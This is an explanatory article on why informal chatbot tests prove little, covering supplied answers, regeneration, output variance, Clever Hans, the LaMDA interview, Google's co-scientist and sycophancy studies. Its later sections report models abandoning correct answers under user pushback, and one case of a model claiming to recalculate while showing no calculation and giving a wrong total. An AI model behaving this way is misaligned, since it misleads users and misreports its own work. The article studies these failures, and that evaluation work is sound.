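# Why informal tests of chatbots prove little: supplied answers, repeated tries and varying output

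## What an informal test is and how a chatbot produces an answer

In an informal test of a chatbot, someone asks it a few questions without a fixed plan and reports the result as evidence of what it can do. These tests appear on social media, in blogs and in product reviews, and some researchers call the practice "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers whether they had ever judged a model by trying their own prompts on it, and 82% said yes. Nearly all of the 51 worked in AI or another technical field, so the figure describes enthusiasts rather than the public. Most of them (92%) judged the replies by whether they were correct. To do that, a tester has to know the right answer beforehand or find it out afterwards, and it matters a lot which they do.

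In an invented case, a woman has had three weeks of tiredness, aching joints and a low fever. She asks a chatbot whether glandular fever, Lyme disease, lupus or rheumatoid arthritis fits best. She adds that her doctor has diagnosed Lyme disease, and the doctor is right. The chatbot favours glandular fever. She presses the button for a new reply, and this time the chatbot picks Lyme disease and explains the choice well. She posts a screenshot of the second reply, with a caption saying that the chatbot worked out in seconds what had taken her doctor two appointments.

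This is a poor test for three reasons. The woman supplied the answer, so the chatbot may simply have repeated it. She asked again until she liked the result, and left the reply she disliked out of the post. And a chatbot's output varies between runs (a run is one fresh attempt at one question), so even an honest report of a single reply would describe only one of several possible outcomes. She need not have been dishonest, and may not have noticed that she was testing anything.

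The illness she mentioned is a candidate answer, meaning a possible answer that the tester puts into the conversation before the model has reached its own. Because the candidate was also correct, she was answer-feeding, which means giving the model the right answer or enough material to reach it. People also suggest answers when they aren't testing a chatbot. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatments contained a leading question, one whose wording shows which answer the asker expects, such as asking whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of which drug would be best. A language model labelled the messages, and a human check of 100 of them found 88% of the labels correct. Users' hints can also be wrong. Two clinicians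 read 75 of the leading questions, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 of them.

### From the conversation to the next word

The program behind a chatbot, a language model, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a similar fragment. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes each step. The model processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called the decoder then selects a token, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens. That token goes at the end of the text, and the cycle repeats.

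The model processes a hint in the same way as the rest of the question. "My doctor says it's Lyme disease" is a string of tokens, just like the descriptions of the fever and aching joints, and the scores for everything that follows depend on all of them together. The model never works through the symptoms alone before it processes the doctor's opinion. A hint from several messages ago can still affect the answer. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, as Tufino (2026) explains in *Demystifying the oracle*, so the chat application stores the conversation and sends the relevant parts again each time.

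A small calculation shows how a hint and a random draw can each produce the posted reply. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, to which the model gives the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Theirs stand for the actions of a customer-service program, but the four illnesses will do equally well. If $z_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

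where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the decoder draws the next token. With no hint in the question, these scores give the following probabilities:

| Temperature | Glandular fever | Lyme disease | Lupus | Rheumatoid arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, the model strongly favours the wrong illness, but one reply in five names the right one, Lyme disease. Someone who keeps asking for new replies will soon see it. If the doctor's diagnosis raises the score for Lyme disease by 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the probability of that answer rises from 20% to 53%. Lyme disease is then the most likely answer, even though the symptoms are the same.

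In a real reply, the name of an illness often takes several tokens, and the model usually writes a good deal before naming one. Since each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next, a different word early on can change the rest of the reply.

Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top candidate, and at zero the decoder always takes the most likely token. Hydari and Iqbal warn that the output can vary even at zero, because the way a company's servers group different people's requests can slightly alter the scores. Many users also cannot set the temperature to zero. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for a web-programming framework, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI reject a temperature setting, while Gemini and DeepSeek ignore it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature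 among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

Tufino built a classroom game that lets students watch the draw happen. It is a short version of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, had pointed out that a chatbot in this game never commits to an object and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. In Tufino's example, the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already said that the object was man-made. It then answered yes when asked whether the object was relatively small, and the game ended with a lamp. Tufino returned to that question and asked it 16 times with the same history. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. Continuing the game from one of the noes led to a car.

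This is a single demonstration with one model, and the resampling ended on a "no" answer, so the 14 to 2 split is not a precise estimate. The game also deliberately leaves the answer open. Tufino expects far less variation when the question tightly constrains the answer, as in a standard physics exercise, and observed that the answer to "Is it man-made?" was more stable. The woman's question probably falls between the game and the physics exercise. Tiredness, fever and sore joints are compatible with all four illnesses on her list, so the model's answer can vary more than in an exercise with one derivable solution.

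### What the button does, and what the screenshot leaves out

Most chatbots offer a button labelled "regenerate" or "try again". Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of an Amazon Web Services guide for people who build chat interfaces, distinguishes pressing this button from typing "try again". When a user presses the button, the application sends exactly the same input again and the model generates a new reply. Typing "try again" sends a new message, so the model's input now includes the old reply and the request for another. The woman pressed the button, so her second reply was a fresh run. If she had typed "are you sure?", she would have signalled that glandular fever was not the answer she wanted, which is a hint when the list has only four options.

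Whether the rejected reply stays available depends on the product. In Gemini, arrows below the reply let the user switch between versions, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. ChatGPT once kept the versions too, but in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, ZhurinovBeket complained that the earlier answer now disappears for good. Either way, a screenshot shows only one version, so someone who sees the woman's post cannot tell which try produced the reply.

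The input may also contain things that the user did not type that day. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a reply can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the region. Remembered details can also shape the queries that ChatGPT sends to a web search, and the search results also become input. So the woman could have left her doctor out of the question and still supplied the answer, because she had discussed Lyme disease with ChatGPT the week before or because the clinic's letter was in her email. An attached lab report with the diagnosis in its last line would supply the answer more directly. ChatGPT sometimes lists under a reply the personal sources it used, but OpenAI notes that the list may be incomplete and that a shared link to the conversation omits it. To exclude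 such material, a tester can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before starting.

### Four claims that one screenshot may have to carry

How much any of this matters depends on what the screenshot is supposed to prove. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue that people can judge a test result as evidence only if they specify the claim it is meant to support. In their example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, four of the same researchers reduce this to asking exactly what the claim is, what the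 test covered, and whether the two match. They had in mind benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers report scores, but their questions apply equally well to a screenshot.

At a minimum, the illness post could show that the chatbot can identify an illness at least once. One success is enough for that, if someone has checked the answer and the tester did not supply it. OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026) describes a real case. Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff whose doctors had misdiagnosed her for years, entered her symptoms into ChatGPT, which suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia. Genetic testing later confirmed it. The case would support this modest claim even if the right name had come up only on the tenth try, because the confirmation came from outside the conversation. The invented post does not support even that, because it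 shows only that a chatbot can argue well for a diagnosis it has already been given. With only four names on the list, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time.

Some readers will go further and take the post to mean that the chatbot usually gets such questions right. That is a claim about a rate, so it needs a count of all runs, including the bad ones. It also needs many different patients, since a model could be dependable on one set of symptoms and hopeless on the next. Collecting stories does not help much. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) describes Bethany Crystal, whom ChatGPT urged to seek immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk, and who turned out to have a rare autoimmune disorder. It also describes a patient with testicular cancer whom an AI advised to try ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug, and a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting down on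 salt, took sodium bromide and later hallucinated. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for wellness advice each week. With that many users, both kinds of story would turn up whether the chatbot was right 60% of the time or 95%. The rate also can't be inferred from how impressive the best reply is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency, meaning similar behaviour over repeated runs under identical conditions, from raw capability, and warns that improving capability does not automatically improve consistency.

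Then there is the claim that the chatbot does it without help, which is what "worked out" in the woman's caption suggests. Here more runs of the same question are useless, because every one of them would contain the doctor's diagnosis. What the claim needs is a matched control: the same conversation with only the suspected influence removed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, put the general worry as a question in a talk on evaluating language models: is the tester measuring something intrinsic to the model, or an artifact of the prompt? Help need not be as blatant as naming the illness, either. The list of four was help, since a patient who only describes her symptoms leaves the model to find Lyme disease among everything that causes fever and sore joints. (As a patient she was quite right to mention the diagnosis. Someone who wants good advice should tell the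 chatbot whatever is relevant, and it is only as a test that the conversation suffers.)

The caption also compares the chatbot with a doctor who was not given the answer. More often, people claim that one chatbot does better than another. A fair test of that claim gives both systems the same questions, hints and number of tries, and the judge should not know which system wrote which reply. The claim should also specify which users the winner is better for. Itzhak and colleagues had language models compare answers to programming problems from the standpoint of different kinds of user. When the imagined user was a beginner and the problems had their original benchmark wording, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of its comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. It won 77% after the researchers rewrote the problems the way such a beginner might put them, but only 6% after they rewrote them without a particular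 user in mind. The users and judges were simulated, but the result lends some support to people who try models on their own work before choosing one, instead of expecting a stranger's favourite to suit them.

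## Demonstrations in which the tester already knew the answer

Whoever grades a chatbot's reply has to know the right answer. Often the same person asks the questions, and they can give the answer away without meaning to. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse tested more than a century ago.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse named Hans answer questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, add, read, and recognise dates and musical notes. A panel of 13 experts looked for deception and found none, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran tests, described in his book *Clever Hans*, in which the questioner sometimes knew the answer and sometimes did not, while the kinds of question stayed the same.

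To test reading, Pfungst had Hans look at number cards that nobody present could see. In one series von Osten asked the questions himself. Hans tapped 14 times for an 8, 8 times for a 4 and 17 times for a 10. After each failure von Osten asked again, now knowing the number, and Hans got it right. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum.

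| Task | Right when the questioner did not know the answer | Right when he knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the middle column to chance. In a calendar test, though, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and the horse's keeper, who was present, knew the answers for those four. In a spelling test, Hans tapped out the row and place of each letter in a table. Pfungst knew that "a" came first and had deliberately learned where "s" was, but he did not know the other positions. Hans got "a" and "s" right and every other letter wrong.

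Pfungst found the explanation by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements involuntarily. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6%) when large blinders blocked his view. (Horse Journals attributes these scores to whether the questioner knew the answer, but they come from the blinders test.) Hans was very good at reading tiny movements, and his audience had mistaken this skill for arithmetic.

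Von Osten's own experiments also misled him. He thought Hans could hear questions that he spoke only inwardly, so he tried blocking the sound, for instance with ear-muffs on the horse or a placard in front of his own mouth. Of 20 answers with the sound supposedly blocked, 19 were wrong. When he used thinner muffs or left a gap, all 28 were right. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even silently. Von Osten's tests had not controlled for his own movements. He had known which result to expect on each trial, and Pfungst attributed the pattern to autosuggestion.

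In December 1904 a scientific commission announced that the horse Hans could not reason and had been trained unintentionally. But Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller who inherited Hans in 1909, rejected Pfungst's explanation (Center for Inquiry, 2013).

### Steering with follow-up prompts

Hans needed a person to show him when to stop, and a chatbot can get the same help from its user. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, made this argument in 2023 in Communications of the ACM. When the model gives an answer that the user knows is wrong, the user asks it to look again, and it gives a different one. The user stops when the right answer appears. The chatbot seems to have reasoned its way to the solution, but Kambhampati credits its accuracy to the human, who may not have meant to steer it.

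Suppose the chatbot in the invented case knows no medicine, names one of the four illnesses at random, and never repeats one that the user has questioned. If the patient asks "are you sure?" after each wrong answer and says thank you after the right one, the conversation will always end at Lyme disease, after two and a half answers on average. A patient without a diagnosis doesn't know which answers to question, so she can do no better than a blind guess. Kambhampati similarly doubts the method's relevance to planning problems when the user neither knows the solution nor can check one. Most people who want an answer from a chatbot are in that situation.

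He proposes three questions to ask about any result that took follow-up prompts. Did a person or a program write the prompts? Who certified that the final answer was correct? Did the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or were they only requests to try again? In the invented case, the patient prompted the model by hand and certified the answer herself, from what her doctor had told her. Pressing the button for a new reply added no knowledge to the input, so at that stage she influenced the result only by deciding when to stop. Typing "think about tick bites" would have added a good deal of knowledge.

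The third question is harder to answer than it looks, because even "are you sure?" is a hint if the tester types it only after wrong answers. To avoid this, the tester must also type it after right answers, and accept the result even if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Kambhampati himself preferred to remove the person from the process. In his group's cleanest set-up, a separate program checked each plan against the rules of the problem, sent prompts back to the model and certified the final plan. Such a checker also helps the model, perhaps a lot. But unlike a tester who has seen the answer, it can give the same help on a problem nobody has solved yet, so a success rate measured with it should carry over to new problems of the same kind.

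His group began testing models in the summer of 2022, when, as he recalls, most claims that they could reason were still somewhat anecdotal. The researchers used problems from domains in an international planning competition, including Blocks World, a puzzle about moving blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. GPT-3's results contradicted the anecdotes. GPT-3.5 did better and GPT-4 better still, but GPT-4 solved only about 30% of the Blocks World problems, and fewer in the other domains. When the group renamed the actions and objects without changing the puzzles' logic, GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply, while standard planning programs had no trouble.

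Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4 had mostly been retrieving patterns from familiar problems. The renaming test supports this, though less firmly than he suggests, because unfamiliar names also make a puzzle harder to follow, and a person who could solve the original might well struggle with the disguised version. The scores come from models of 2022 and 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are no guide to how well a current model plans. The point about steering doesn't depend on these scores. A user who knows the answer may still help a model that can plan well, and it is hard to tell from the transcript alone how much of the success was the model's own.

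Kambhampati also examined several papers that credited language models with planning. In some, the steps did not interfere with one another, so little planning was needed. In others, a person had resolved the conflicts through repeated prompting. This suggests that steering occurs in published research as well as casual posts, but he does not say how many papers it affected.

### A leading question about sentience

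A tester can also put an answer into the opening question without knowing whether that answer is true. By 2022, Google had asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its chatbot LaMDA showed prejudice, for instance against particular religions. Michigan Public (2022) reported that he kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest, and one day it told him it had a soul. He published a transcript, which spread quickly, and Google placed him on paid leave.

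Near the start of the transcript as presented in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes that "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient" and asks whether this is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and adds that it is a person. The question assumes that LaMDA is sentient and concerns only publicity, so even a "no" would not have denied sentience. Later, Lemoine tells LaMDA that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person, which could influence the replies that follow in the same session.

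Editing makes the transcript even harder to judge. In the introduction to the public version, Lemoine says that he and a collaborator joined several sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. According to the internal document he wrote for Google, the interview came from nine conversations, four of his from 28 March 2022 and five of the collaborator's from two days later. The editors sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. Where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the replies into one long answer. They marked the prompts they had reworded, including the question about wanting people to know. Because of the rewording, readers of the edited text can't be certain what LaMDA was responding to.

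Lemoine was open about much of this. He linked to the full conversations in the internal document so that colleagues could check the editing, and he conceded there that nobody could yet answer the question of sentience definitively. In the interview he even asks LaMDA whether he might be projecting, but its reply is open to the same doubt as its other claims.

The interview has no matched control. Lemoine could have repeated the opening and asked neutrally whether LaMDA was sentient, or told it that he assumed it would like people to know that it wasn't. If LaMDA had agreed with that too, its original "Absolutely" would have been very weak evidence. If it had objected, the original answer would have been more than agreement with the questioner, though still far from proof of sentience. Pfungst had an easier job because he could check the right answer by looking at the card. Lemoine also found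 that LaMDA's personas could differ from one conversation to the next, which is another reason not to rely on an interview assembled from nine conversations.

### Google's co-scientist and the superbug question

In a more recent case, the testers knew the answer and tried to keep it from the system. In February 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", a group of programs built on its Gemini 2.0 model. Some search the scientific literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise the proposals and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked it a question about the spread of antibiotic resistance that their laboratories had already answered. News coverage soon followed, including a BBC article headlined *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

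A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, called a capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to the bacterium. A tail usually fits only one species or even one strain. Bacterial chromosomes can also contain short stretches of DNA that spread by exploiting phages. Penadés studies a family of these called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. His group had found almost identical cf-PICIs in quite different bacteria, including one cf-PICI that appeared in seven species. The question was how the same piece of DNA had got into all of these bacteria when each tail fits so few hosts.

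*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski et al., 2025) gives the laboratory's answer. The islands build their own small capsids and pack their DNA inside. These capsids leave the cell without tails and cannot infect anything until they join, outside the cell, with spare tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacterium receives the DNA. The researchers call this tail piracy.

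The two scientists hadn't planned to ask a question with a known answer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a podcast interview, Costa says he first asked about a 70-year-old open problem in conjugation, a different way bacteria exchange DNA. The system returned five hypotheses that impressed him, but checking even the best would have taken months. Penadés saw that they could grade a reply at once if they asked about tail piracy, which they had worked out but not yet published. Two days later they again had five ranked hypotheses, and the top one was that cf-PICI capsids interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was astonished and emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research. Google replied that it did not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

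### How much of the superbug answer was already public

Costa is confident that the unpublished result had not leaked, because the team was applying for a patent and had kept the manuscript secret. But much of the answer was already public, spread across separate sources. The group had published a paper on these islands in 2023, and He and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that cf-PICIs make their own capsids, package their DNA independently, and need only tails from a phage. Biologists also knew that tails largely determine which hosts a phage can infect, and had evidence that phages make more tails than they use. Penadés adds that people had known for 50 or 60 years how to get working particles by mixing heads from one batch of defective phages with tails from another. The new finding was that cf-PICI capsids leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from phages of other species.

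Accounts of what the researchers gave the system vary. Live Science mentions a short prompt. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, writes that the researchers supplied only information that had been public before the discovery. In Imperial's own announcement, *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Levey lists web searches, research papers and databases among the system's sources, along with private documents that people had submitted by hand. These accounts can all be true, since a private document need not contain the result. It may not matter much whether anyone attached the 2023 paper, because the system searches the literature itself and could start from the fact that the islands lack only a tail. Inferring that they use different tails is then a short step, though the specialists had missed it for years.

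"Everything was there", Penadés says on the podcast, and he is frustrated that his group did not see it. Like other phage biologists, he had assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle, head and tail together. So when an island packed its DNA but did not transfer, he blamed the receiving bacteria. He thinks the system did well because it connected known facts without making this assumption. It gave the final picture but not how the particles form. When the scientists objected that the hypothesis made no sense without that, the system's reply was, he says, "crap". He credits it with two other good suggestions. One was to examine the proteins that join the capsid to the tail, which the laboratory already knew to be important. The other was that the islands might also spread by conjugation, which his group has started to investigate.

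Steering of the kind Kambhampati describes does not explain the result. The right hypothesis was in the system's first set of five, before the scientists had objected to anything, and the output got worse when they pushed the system further. There was also a partial control, since Penadés says they gave the same input to other AI systems and none came close. If the prompt had revealed the answer, at least some of the other systems should have found it.

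The scientists' knowledge could still have helped through the choice of question. People who have just solved a problem know which puzzle mattered and which observations were distractions. Costa says in Imperial's announcement that researchers spend a lot of time identifying the right questions to ask, but he and Penadés could ask theirs with hindsight. Penadés calls this the perfect problem for a test because all the pieces were available, and he thinks that both his team and Google were lucky. The headlines' comparison of two days with ten years is also lopsided, because the ten years included the experiments that showed the idea to be true.

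An account of the test appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, when Google DeepMind also announced that it would open the system to individual researchers. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system had "only minimal background information" and that its hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery". Penadés and Costa are among the authors, but the second quotation is a stronger claim than Penadés made on the podcast. The system's hypothesis matched the conclusion that capsids use many kinds of tail, but the explanation of how they come to do so came from the laboratory.

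The same paper has tests in which nobody knew the answer beforehand. Oncologists picked five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for a type of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against that leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one worked in several cell lines. In a separate project on liver scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford told Dolan that he had used a single prompt. The system proposed three types of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Peltz had also chosen two targets himself because the published evidence for them was stronger, and drugs against those had no effect. The numbers are tiny, and experts helped choose what to test. But no one could have steered the system towards a result that did not exist yet,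 and laboratory experiments determined whether the drugs worked.

### What a case report can establish

A case report can establish that a particular distortion happened. Pfungst's does so firmly because he asked the same kinds of question with and without the suspected influence, and the difference between 29 correct sums and 3 is far too large to be luck. The LaMDA transcript establishes less because it shows a leading question without a neutral one for comparison, so we can't tell whether neutral wording would have changed the reply.

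These cases don't show how often chatbot demonstrations depend on the tester's knowledge. Pfungst's percentages describe one horse, and published cases are a poor sample because dull results and dull debunkings rarely make the news. More is known about the co-scientist, which had worked on at least 203 research goals by 3 February 2025. Gottweis and colleagues used these goals to study how its hypotheses improved over time, but the scores came from the system's own tournament, and the paper reports laboratory evidence from only three areas of medicine. Costa's earlier question about conjugation had no known answer and made no headlines, while Penadés's question became famous because the reply could be checked against a finished manuscript.

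## Experiments on questions that supply the answer

A tester can supply the answer by putting it in the question, correcting the chatbot after it replies, or expressing doubt only when the reply is wrong. Researchers measure the effect of these hints by running the same conversation many times with and without them.

Most of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards what the user seems to believe. Following the user can change a wrong answer to the right one (a beneficial revision) or the right answer to a wrong one (a harmful revision). A tester who knows the answer and supplies it will see the beneficial revisions and almost none of the harmful ones. The same chatbot may do much worse for a user who is mistaken.

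Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Most of it arose before developers tuned the models towards replies that people prefer, although this late stage often gets the blame. After learning to imitate example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference tuning.

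### Doubting only the wrong answers

The steering that Kambhampati described works best on yes/no questions, because a model that changes its answer can only switch to the other one. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 such questions and always switches when the tester doubts its answer. If the tester doubts only the wrong answers, the 50 or so wrong guesses all become right, and the model scores 100% even though its first answers were random.

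In general, let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $b$ the share of wrong answers that become right after the user's doubt, and $h$ the share of right answers that become wrong. The final accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,b \quad \text{if the tester doubts only wrong answers,}$$

$$a(1-h) + (1-a)\,b \quad \text{if the tester doubts every answer.}$$

For the guessing model, $a$ is 0.5 and both $b$ and $h$ are 1, so it scores 100% under selective doubt and 50% when the tester doubts everything. A knowledgeable model that gets 90% right and never changes its answer when doubted scores 90% either way. A tester who used selective doubt would therefore rank the guessing model above the knowledgeable one.

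Real chatbots do not always switch answers. A tester needs to know how often they do, and whether they switch as readily when their first answer was right as when it was wrong.

### What eleven recent models did under pushback

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using a method they call SycoLens. They replay a question and the model's earlier answer, add one line from the user, and ask the model for its final answer. A matched control omits the user's line. The line's effect is the difference between how often the model abandons its answer with the line and without it. The control is needed because a model may change its answer when merely asked again. On long arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of trials with no pushback. The study contains about 760,000 of these replays.

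Some of the user's lines asserted the opposite answer, with varying confidence. Others, such as "Are you sure?" or "I don't think your answer is right," challenged the answer without offering another. The largest set of questions was 240 very short moral stories, and the model had to judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly. In one story the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its trial answers. When the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong, Sonnet 5 agreed.

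Averaged over the models, an opposing opinion increased changes of verdict by 12 to 13 percentage points, the stronger challenges by about 8, and "Are you sure?" by only 2 or 3. But the models differed widely. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38 points when a fairly confident user stated the opposite view, but by only 5 when the user just said that the answer didn't seem right. Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Opus 5's barely changed after either. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study late, changed its usual verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays.

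Across the models, sensitivity to opinions was almost unrelated to sensitivity to challenges. Seeing a chatbot keep its answer after "are you sure?" is therefore little evidence that it would resist an answer the user suggests. The user's exact words also mattered, especially for challenges. Two wordings of the same mild challenge differed by 20 points in their effect on Sonnet 5.

Hints had much more influence on questions the model answered inconsistently. Huang and Zhang had asked each question 21 times beforehand to measure this. Where at least four of the 21 answers went against the majority, the fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than where all 21 agreed. Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 92 points on the ten stories where they had been most divided and by 17.5 on those where they had all agreed. Since people like to try chatbots on difficult questions, hints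 in informal tests may often have this larger effect.

The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so the researchers used arithmetic to separate beneficial from harmful revisions. The model had to follow a small program that repeatedly adds a number to a running total or subtracts it, depending on whether the total is even, and then say whether the total after a certain number of rounds was above or below a threshold. Six of the eleven models took this test. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too good at it for the questions to be useful, and the researchers did not run it on the other three.

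Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pushback by checking its work. Visible calculations appeared in 15% of its replies in the control, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback. When it recalculated, it ended on the correct side in 85% to 94% of cases. A fairly confident opposing opinion led it to abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points.

Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer when the user disagreed. The same opinion from the user led it to abandon right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 percentage points. When its reply showed no calculation, it switched 98% of the time. In one conversation, it had correctly answered that the total after 54 rounds was below 93.5, although it gave the total as 93 when it was really 87. The user then said they were fairly confident that the total was larger. Haiku 4.5 replied that it would recalculate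 carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new total of 94.

A tester who contradicted only wrong answers would often see both models arrive at the right one, and might describe both as correcting themselves.

Praise can also distort a test. In another experiment, the researchers put a bare wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. When the user offered no opinion and asked for a final answer, the two models corrected the error 11% and 41% of the time. When the user first endorsed the wrong answer, the models almost never corrected it.

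The arithmetic comes from one family of programs and each pushback is a single sentence, so the percentages may not carry over to a long conversation about an illness. Nine of the eleven models also ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, and not everyone uses them that way. But the models are recent and the controls are tight, and the results show that giving way to the user is not a problem only of old or weak chatbots.

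### How one model can look 81% or 22% accurate

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared right and wrong hints. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, science and general knowledge. Each model then saw short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In the baseline, three peers named the right answer and the other three named different wrong ones. In the other conditions, all six agreed on either the right answer or a wrong one.

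With mixed peers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six peers were wrong, they abandoned 62.9%. Right peers had a smaller effect. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with mixed peers and 51.5% when all six were right. The researchers offer two explanations. First, the peers gave no reasons, and an answer alone may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not enough to help it with a problem it could not solve. Second, the questions that a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

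These rates show how far a hint can move a score. Take a model that gets 60% of questions right unaided. If the tester always supplies the right answer, the model keeps its 60% and corrects 51.5% of the rest:

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.515 \approx 0.81$$

If the tester always supplies a wrong answer, the model loses 62.9% of what it had right:

$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.629) \approx 0.22$$

So the same model could look 81% or 22% accurate, depending on the tester's hints. The calculation assumes that a right answer always stays right after a right hint, which is surely close to the truth. It also assumes that a wrong answer stays wrong after a wrong hint, which is less certain. A model that reconsiders may find the right answer by chance, so 22% could be slightly too low.

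The bigger uncertainty is which rates to use. Doing the same sum with each model's own rates gives very different results:

| Revision rates taken from | Apparent accuracy, always given the right answer | Apparent accuracy, always given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 49% |
| All four together | 81% | 22% |

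Qwen almost always copied its peers, so its score would measure little besides the tester's knowledge. Gemma mostly kept its first answer. All four are small models from 2024 or earlier, and six unanimous peers are not the same as one user, so the 81% and 22% illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates for a current chatbot.

### Answers and clues inside the question

To measure the effect of a hint in a question, researchers also ask the question without it. In *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o solved 17.5% of a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, without a hint. It solved 47.9% when the question included the right answer and attributed it to a respected professor, and 70.8% when the prompt presented the right answer as restricted data.

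A wrong answer from the professor left GPT-4o's score almost unchanged, at 18.9%. The model solved so few of these problems that it had few right answers to lose, so this result does not necessarily contradict Qu and colleagues. On an easier set, where GPT-4o started at 68%, wrong hints lowered its score by an average of 9.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 23.

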